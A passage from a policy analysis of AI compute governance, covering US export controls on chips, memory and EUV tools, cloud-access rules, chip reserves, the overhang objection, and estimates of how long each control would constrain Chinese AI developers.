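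Governments could also use foundries to favour a particular buyer. Sastry and colleagues mention the US Defense Production Act, which lets the government place orders that suppliers must fill first. Such an order could move AI chips from one American developer to another without building a new fab. This would help in an emergency, but a government could also use it to give a favoured company the lead.

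### Access to cloud computing

A Chinese company can use American chips in Malaysia without importing any of them. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill on this kind of remote use, the Remote Access Security Act (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). In November BIS issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026).

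The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the rule's measure of chip speed, to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. TechCrunch calculates that this threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). OpenAI had about 2,300 times that much computing power at the end of 2025.

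The limit treats sites that share work over a network as one data centre. A customer could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be enough to run finished models but not to train a very large one.

Unlike the other rules in force, this one affects chips that are already running. A foreign data centre that starts renting its chips to a Chinese company needs a new authorisation, even if it bought the chips years ago for another purpose, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

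According to Holland & Knight, the obligation covers a customer outside China that trains a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the law presumes that the exporter knows about the forbidden use. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

On paper, the control takes at most three months to work. BIS's main threat against a foreign operator is to refuse it future chips, which is a weaker threat to a company that already has all the chips it wants than to one that plans to expand. The rule does not affect chips that Chinese companies already run in China.

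### Mechanisms built into new chips

Sastry and colleagues describe several controls that designers could build into hardware. These could limit how many other chips a chip connects to, allow restrictions to be applied remotely, or keep a chip out of a large training run until several parties agree.

US law does not yet require any of these. The Chip Security Act, the third bill in the defence package, deals only with locating chips. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Location checks by electronic ping and periodic audits at the buyer's site would both count.

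Rehman objects that smugglers who expect an audit could move chips beforehand, and that a year is too long. Large-scale smuggling undermines export controls, and *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls location checks a key proposal for enforcing them.

If designers must build a mechanism into the chip, it covers only chips made after the requirement begins. Suppose the stock is S at the start of a year and grows G-fold. The new chips then make up G·S − S of a total of G·S, which is a share of

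1 − 1/G

If the stock triples in a year, the mechanism covers 67 percent of it at the end of that year, and 89 percent (1 − 1/9) after a second year of tripling. If deliveries instead stay at the level expected for 2026, the stock grows 1.63-fold in the first year and about 2.3-fold over two years, so coverage reaches just under 40 percent after one year and about 56 percent after two.

The formula assumes that old chips keep running and that nobody can add the mechanism to them later. A software update could add it to some of them, though a smuggler would have a strong incentive not to install it. Even high coverage leaves a lot of compute uncontrolled. A developer that kept only its old chips would have as much uncontrolled compute after two years as when the requirement began.

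If Congress enacted the bill in December 2026 and officials took the full year to implement it, coverage would start from zero in December 2027. If the stock of chips abroad tripled each year, the bill would cover 67 percent of it by the end of 2028. The bill would not affect chips that stay in the United States.

| Lever | Who holds it | What it acts on | First effect on computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
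| New chipmaking tools | Netherlands, United States, Japan | Future flow | 15 to 23 months, or more than two years if the buyer has not yet ordered |
| HBM | South Korea, United States | Flow | About two months after stockpiles run out |
| Finished chips | United States | Flow | Days, with a large shortfall after two or three quarters |
| Foundries and packaging | Taiwan, United States | Flow | Two to six months |
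| Cloud access | United States, through exporters and data centres | Stock | At once, or within 90 days for existing services |
| Built-in mechanisms | Chip designers, under US law | Flow at first, and more of the stock each year | Up to a year for the rule, then gradual |

### Controlling a takeoff that runs on installed chips

If software drives the first phase of a takeoff, a government that controls only new supply would have little influence over that phase. In the bumpy scenario, software and new deliveries together raise effective compute 1,600- to 2,600-fold in the first year. If a government stopped every delivery on the first day, software alone would still raise it 1,000-fold. At a steady pace of software progress, the ban would delay developers by roughly four to seven weeks, and a ban on chipmaking tools would not delay them at all that year.

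Supply controls would have more effect if experiments need chips as much as they need researchers, because each blocked delivery would then slow software progress too. They would also matter more in the gradual scenario, where more than half of the growth comes from hardware.

Current export rules target China and other embargoed countries. But the developers most likely to start a software explosion are American, and export rules do not limit what they do with chips at home.

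Supporters of compute governance can reply that rules on chips already installed could work during this phase. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from a few large companies that can already disconnect a customer, so a government could act through those companies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research. They also want governments, data centre operators and AI companies to prepare ways to pause particular research work.

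Chan and colleagues add that developers might have to meet safety requirements before they expand automated research, or accept a limit on how much AI abilities may increase in a given period. Governments would need to prepare these measures before a takeoff, because AI would then advance faster than legislatures normally work.

These measures raise practical problems that export bans do not. Operators would have to distinguish research from customer work, often in the same building, and reporting on that work would expose private information. Google and Meta own many of their chips, so a regulator could not rely on an independent provider to cut off their access. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

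### What long lead times reveal

Fabs are hard to build in secret because applications are often public, as TSMC's in Tainan and SpaceX's in Texas were. On the Tainan and Taichung schedules, a request for land comes 26 to 34 months before the first trial wafers. Tool orders can come even earlier, since some of ASML's customers ask about machines several years ahead.

Regulators could look for tool orders that ordinary demand does not explain, such as an AI developer reserving EUV tools for itself. They would need the toolmakers' help, because buyers do not always disclose their orders.

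Data centres leave similar traces, since they need building permits and a large supply of power. Sastry and colleagues suggest finding out what happens inside them through reports from cloud companies on large training runs and an international registry of AI chips. Malaysia's trade minister announced a step in this direction in November 2026, saying that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

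A software explosion might leave few of these traces, because a developer could start one in an existing building by moving chips from serving customers to research. Chan and colleagues therefore want developers to report what share of research AI systems do, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They argue that existing laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify which figures companies must report. The spending figures would also help show whether experiments need more chips, and so how effective controls on the chip supply would be.

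### Proposals to pace AI through compute

The simplest proposal is a yearly quota on AI chip production, which Sastry and colleagues discuss without endorsing. A quota would slow the growth of compute and might give safety research time to catch up. It would also raise prices, hurt buyers who already struggle to afford chips, and discourage companies from building fabs that governments might later want.

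Another proposed control is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the best new AI chips at market prices and then decide how quickly to sell them or rent them out. Officials might review the evidence every six months. If AI was advancing too fast, they could deliver half of each order and hold the other half for at least another six months. They could rent out the stored chips for low-risk work in the meantime.

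Companies would have a reason to keep building fabs because the government would still buy the chips. Sastry and colleagues compare the chip reserve to central banks and to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The drawbacks of a chip reserve are its upfront cost, the chips' loss of value as better ones appear, and the great power it would give the officials in charge.

In an example from Sastry and colleagues, a reserve that held back half of all deliveries would let the stock of chips double in a year when it would otherwise have tripled. They acknowledge that developers would keep the chips they already owned and that their algorithms would keep improving. A reserve would slow a gradual takeoff far more than one driven by software.

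A government that acts alone might slow its own companies while rivals catch up. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries negotiate agreements against destabilising AI development and fund research on how to check compliance. They also recommend that countries share incident reports and set common rules for reporting early warning signs. These steps would be easier to agree on.

An agreement on new chips would need few members, because companies in about half a dozen countries control the main steps of production. Inspectors could check compliance by counting tools, wafers and chips. An agreement on the use of installed chips would be more useful in a software-led takeoff but harder to reach. It would need the consent of every country with large data centres, including China, and inspectors would have to learn what the chips were computing.

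Countries could instead pool money and computing power in a joint international project, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Sastry and colleagues point out that rival states have worked together on projects such as the International Space Station. A chip reserve could supply such a project before supplying companies.

### The objection that a freeze stores up progress

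A common objection to a chip freeze is that AI would improve more suddenly after it ended than it would have without one. During the freeze, developers would find better algorithms that they could not fully use, and afterward they would apply them all at once to a large new supply of chips. Researchers call this build-up an overhang.

Suppose the chip stock and software efficiency would each triple every year, but governments put all new chips into a reserve for two years. Effective compute would grow ninefold over that period, from software alone, instead of 81-fold. If governments then released the whole reserve, effective compute would grow another ninefold as soon as owners could install the chips, adding two years of hardware growth within weeks or months.

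The size of the jump after a freeze ends depends on where in the supply chain governments impose it. If they had stopped production instead of storing the output, there would be no reserve to release. Fabs could restart, but the first chips would take about 24 weeks, and the stock would then grow by at most about two-thirds a year at the old rate of output. If governments had blocked new fabs or tools, lifting the ban would add nothing for years. Long lead times therefore protect against a sudden rebound, but they also make a mistaken freeze slow to undo, as Sastry and colleagues note about quotas.

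Governments could release a reserve in stages, which would spread the jump over several years, but they would have to resist pressure from companies and rival countries to release it all at once.

Another reply is that most software gains would work on installed chips straight away. Only methods that need larger training runs than those chips allow would wait for new hardware. The transformer, which works best at large scale, shows that such methods exist.

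How many unused methods would build up during a freeze depends on whether researchers need large experiments to discover what works at scale, which is disputed. If they do, a freeze would slow discovery, and few unused methods would accumulate. If small experiments are enough, researchers could keep finding methods that help only at larger scale, and the overhang could be large. A freeze on chips alone would be riskiest in that case, because developers could make rapid progress on the chips they had and then gain again when new ones arrived.

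## How long the control points stay usable

A chip reserve or an export ban works only while the countries outside it need the chips and cannot make their own. That could end if a rival builds its own supply chain, better software gets the same result from fewer chips, governments change their policies, or AI speeds up factory construction. China matters most because current controls target it and no other embargoed country has a comparable chip industry.

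### What China can make in late 2026

Memory limits China's AI chip production more than processor manufacturing does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or finer at the end of 2025, and forecasts 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That is much less than TSMC's capacity of at least 160,000 a month at 3 nanometres alone, but more than enough for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, which needs at most 20,000 a month in SemiAnalysis' baseline.

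SMIC's processors are worse and take longer to make. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to Epoch AI. JP Morgan estimates that a Huawei processor takes about eight months from the first step on the wafer to the finished package, compared with three months on a similar process at TSMC (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

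Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the top of the uncertainty range. Epoch AI based its Huawei estimate on the memory available for each type of chip. The last column of the table divides the total using Epoch AI's finding that an Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100.

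| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably slower Chinese memory, not HBM | About 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | About 345,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | About 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | About 40,000 |

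About 44 percent of Huawei's computing power for 2026 depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out during the year. Chips with Chinese HBM provide computing power equal to only about half a percent of Nvidia's total.

Even that may be generous. Downing (2026) writes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in November 2026, and that Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it ships. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei developed it with CXMT, China's largest memory maker.

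Rising prices also suggest a shortage. Chinese AI chips became 20 to 50 percent more expensive within two months, according to a Reuters report relayed by CNews's *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026). Huawei raised the price of its 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

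Growth in China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will help Huawei catch up with Nvidia only slowly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would therefore produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

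If a Chinese memory fab ordered in December 2026 took the three to five years that Wei gives for logic fabs, it would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main problem by then to be its weak processors, and thinks they will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

### The Chinese EUV prototype

Better processors need better lithography. Reuters reported in late 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* describes it in detail. The team, which reportedly includes former ASML engineers, finished the machine in early 2025 by reverse-engineering parts of ASML's systems and using components from older machines bought second-hand. At the time of the report, the prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip, and its optics lagged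 behind those of Zeiss.

Huawei coordinates the project, and one of its senior executives, Richard Yu, has since confirmed that China is developing EUV equipment, but he gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026). When China advertised a breakthrough in October 2026, The Korea Herald ran the headline *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

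The published forecasts are more than a decade apart, partly because they refer to different events.

| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's target | Prototype makes working chips | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Prototype makes working chips | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | All-Chinese DUV tools, and EUV tools not yet ready for commercial use | 2030 |
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | China is 10 to 15 years behind | 2034 to 2039, if the gap is time to catch up |
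| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial production with Chinese EUV tools | Late 2030s |

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) bases its dates on ASML's history. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. If China took the same 13 years from the completion of the Shenzhen prototype, it would reach commercial production in 2038. A working chip in 2028 or 2030 would therefore be compatible with the late forecasts.

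ASML's history is a single case, though, and China's position is different. Chinese engineers know which technical path succeeded, and the state is paying for the effort. But ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, many of which China would have to learn to make at the same time.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China could demonstrate an EUV machine but probably won't have one fit for mass production within the next decade (The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*). He points out that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never mastered EUV.

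Once China had a reliable EUV tool, it would still have to produce it in volume. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that Chinese lithography is stuck at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Those are the older DUV machines, of which China imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024, or roughly 45 a year, according to Low and colleagues. If China made five EUV tools a year, they would support about 1.4 gigawatts of new AI chips annually at Patel's ratio of 3.5 tools per gigawatt, while the tools ASML may ship in 2028 alone would support 31 gigawatts.

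At current lead times, a Chinese company would have to order an EUV fab between 2033 and 2035 to have it at full output in 2038, so foreign governments would probably know about it in advance.

Low and colleagues expect Chinese DUV tools good enough for 7-nanometre chips to enter large-scale use in the mid-2030s, about five years later than Patel does. Until then, SMIC can expand its most advanced production only with imported machines. The Netherlands still lets some Chinese fabs buy one suitable model, but the MATCH Act would stop those sales.

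Huawei also hopes to avoid the need for EUV by stacking layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It expects to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. It already uses the technique in a phone processor, but Epoch AI does not expect it in Huawei's AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack layers made on a much finer process.

### Software that needs fewer chips

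Better software can weaken a control even if no chip crosses a border, because it lowers the compute needed for a given ability. A simple formula gives the rate of this decline in required compute.

Suppose an ability requires an amount of compute K today, and a developer outside the controls has a stock S. Each year the requirement falls by a factor e and the stock grows by a factor g. After t years the requirement is K/e^t and the stock is S · g^t. The developer reaches the ability when the two are equal, which happens when (e · g)^t = K/S. Taking logarithms gives

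t = ln(K/S) / ln(e · g)

If K is 100, S is 5, e is 3 and g is 2, the developer starts with one twentieth of the compute it needs. The window is ln(20)/ln(6), or about 1.7 years.

The value of e is uncertain. Davidson and colleagues put it at about 3, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 to 10, and Chan and colleagues' doubling every 4.5 months is equivalent to 6.3. In the table, the gap stays twentyfold and the other numbers vary.

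| Yearly fall in the requirement (e) | Yearly growth of the stock (g) | Window |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.7 years |
| 6.3-fold | 2-fold | 1.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2-fold | 1 year |
| 3-fold | None | 2.7 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2-fold | 5 months |

Stopping the growth of the outside stock adds a year to the window at a threefold e, while halving the stock once adds less than five months. Governments that can do only one of these should generally stop the growth, provided they act early enough to benefit.

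The 1,000-fold row corresponds to the bumpy scenario only if the outside developer also gets the new software. If the leader keeps its methods secret and others cannot reproduce them, e stays near its usual value for everyone else and the window does not shrink. In that case, the security of a few companies' research could matter more than the chip supply.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while OpenAI used about 13 percent. If an AI ability required all of OpenAI's computing power, Chinese companies would reach it in about six months at the same growth rates if they pooled all their chips. A single company with a quarter of the Chinese total would need about 16 months. Pooling would be hard because the chips are in many data centres and already serve customers.

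The formula describes a fixed ability, but the leader keeps improving. If both sides have the same software and their compute grows equally fast, the side with one twentieth of the compute stays 1.7 years behind. If the leader's compute tripled each year and the other side's only doubled, the lag would grow by nearly three months a year. Controls can therefore preserve a lead even though they can't keep any particular ability out of reach for long. For a government worried about a specific danger, such as AI that helps to make weapons, the relevant figure is how long the other side takes to reach that ability.

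The formula also leaves out data, skilled researchers and other things a developer needs, and it assumes that the compute requirement can keep falling. As the requirement neared some minimum, it would fall more slowly and the window would last longer.

### Changes in government policy

Governments can end a control faster than engineers can. The US banned sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China until December 2025, when President Trump said approved customers could buy it. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies had held off because of guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones.

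Several large internet companies then obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it was no longer shipping any of the licensed chips to mainland China (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). It has not said how much of its recent revenue from licensed chips in China came from the H200.

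In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would provide 3.4 times the computing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

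Five percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 was 600,000 to 800,000 H100 equivalents. With Huawei's 2026 output, China would have about 1.5 to 1.7 million at the end of 2026, or 4 to 5 percent of the world total. Three million H200s would raise that share to 11 to 14 percent and, by the window formula, shorten the window by about seven months. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would shorten it by about two months. The estimate leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

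Leakage has also been large. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so that would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips, as many as Huawei will make in 2026. Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's output further. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei got ten times as much HBM from smugglers in 2028 as from Chinese makers, its output would rise from about 1 percent of Nvidia's to about 11 percent.

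The new rule on remote access has a legal weakness. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers, which suggests that it needed one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule apparently expands the agency's authority. The law firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 (National Law Review).

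The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had already said it would not enforce. An agency can drop a control this way without a vote in Congress.

China can put pressure on the United States in return. It had suspended its ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which industry needs, but only until late November 2026. That month its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Shipments of rare earths were still far below their level before the trade war, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*. Washington may give up a chip control in exchange for minerals, regardless of the control's value for AI.

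Allied cooperation is also uncertain. If the MATCH Act passed, the Netherlands and Japan might comply, or they might resist a law that claims authority over their companies. South Korea's position on memory chips matters just as much.

### AI that helps to build a new supply chain

Advanced AI could shorten the time China needs to replace foreign suppliers. Under the three lead times assumed earlier, a Chinese memory fab ordered in December 2026 would reach full output in December 2030 at today's pace, in mid-2029 if AI did the desk work, and in December 2027 if AI also transformed the physical work. The last date would require AI far beyond anything available in December 2026.

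AI has more room to speed up EUV, because most of the wait is research. On ASML's timetable, China is about 11 years from commercial use. If AI halved the remaining time, Chinese chipmakers would reach commercial use in the middle of 2032. If AI cut it to a quarter, they would do so in the autumn of 2029.

Two things make the shorter dates less likely. AI would have to find a way around slow steps such as making and aligning the mirrors for an EUV machine, which takes Zeiss months. China would also need access to the AI, which American companies might withhold.

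AI that helps China build its own chip supply chain could also help ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix, so the gap in output might stay wide even after China's supply chain was complete. A government would then lose the power to stop Chinese production but could keep its lead in total compute.

### Whether export controls work

McGuire argues that the controls are working and should stay, and later evidence on Chinese output supports him. In his most generous case, he assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million chips, equivalent to slightly less than 4 percent. Both expect Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, because Huawei has to use SMIC's older processes.

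Critics reply that the controls created Huawei's market. Some American officials came to fear that broad bans were speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips, and hoped limited H200 sales would slow those efforts (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes several Chinese advances made while restrictions tightened. For example, Huawei now expects its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of its original plan.

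Tom's Hardware reports in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* that some analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90 percent of the country's AI chips. That share is a weak indicator of how much compute China will have, because it can rise even if total sales fall. Releasing a new chip design earlier also doesn't increase the supply of memory for it.

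The dispute depends on what China would have done without the controls. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal to import the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was almost certainly a tactic to get better ones. But Beijing also held back the more powerful H200 after Washington approved it. It may have been waiting for an even better chip, but the simpler explanation is that it wants a market for Chinese chips whether or not American ones are available. If so, selling more Nvidia chips would do little to slow Chinese chipmakers, and the controls are less to blame for their progress.

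The controls also gradually strengthen Chinese toolmakers. Chinese fabs that can't buy foreign tools have to buy from local toolmakers and help them improve, and ASML's machines matured with the same kind of help from customers. That takes years, while the loss of compute starts immediately, so a short takeoff would end before the improved tools made much difference.

Dylan Patel similarly argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that fast AI timelines favour the United States and slow ones favour China. The United States has far more chips now, and China needs time to build its industry. Patel expects that industry to advance quickly, so in his view timelines start to favour China earlier than they would on Low and colleagues' dates.

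Some people go further and say that the controls matter only if takeoff comes soon. If takeoff begins in 2027 or 2028, the controls would matter mainly through their earlier effect on each country's chip stock, because a software-driven takeoff would run mostly on chips already installed. China would enter it with perhaps 4 to 5 percent of the world's AI compute instead of 11 to 14 percent. New bans at that point would come too late to change much.

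If takeoff came in the early 2030s, the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be much weaker by then, but the EUV control would probably be intact. If takeoff was also gradual, more of the progress would depend on chip supply, so the remaining controls would have more effect than in a sudden takeoff. By the late 2030s China might have a complete supply chain, and then only agreements that included China would restrain its developers. The claim that controls matter only in a short timeline is therefore more accurate for HBM than for EUV.

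### Estimated remaining life of each lever

The table shows roughly how long each lever could still hold back a determined Chinese developer, counting from December 2026. The estimates follow from the dates and calculations above, and every lever could stop working sooner if governments stopped enforcing the rules.

| Lever | Remaining life | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| EUV tools | About 11 years, or 5 to 6 if AI halves the remaining time | China needs the 13 years that ASML took, counted from the 2025 prototype |
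| DUV tools | 3 to 9 years | Allies stop the remaining sales, and Chinese tools arrive between Patel's date and Low and colleagues' |
| HBM | 2 to 5 years | Chinese makers expand as Epoch AI expects, and smuggling stays limited |
| Finished chips | At least 3 years | Huawei's chips stay three to four years behind until 2030, and Washington does not license large sales |
| Foundries and packaging | At least 3 years | SMIC gets no further than a 5-nanometre-class process this decade |
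| Cloud access | About 2 years | The rule survives in court but lasts no longer than the administration that issued it |
| Built-in mechanisms | About 2.7 years after they begin, at the end of 2027 at the earliest | A developer has only old chips, with one twentieth of the compute it needs, and e is 3 |
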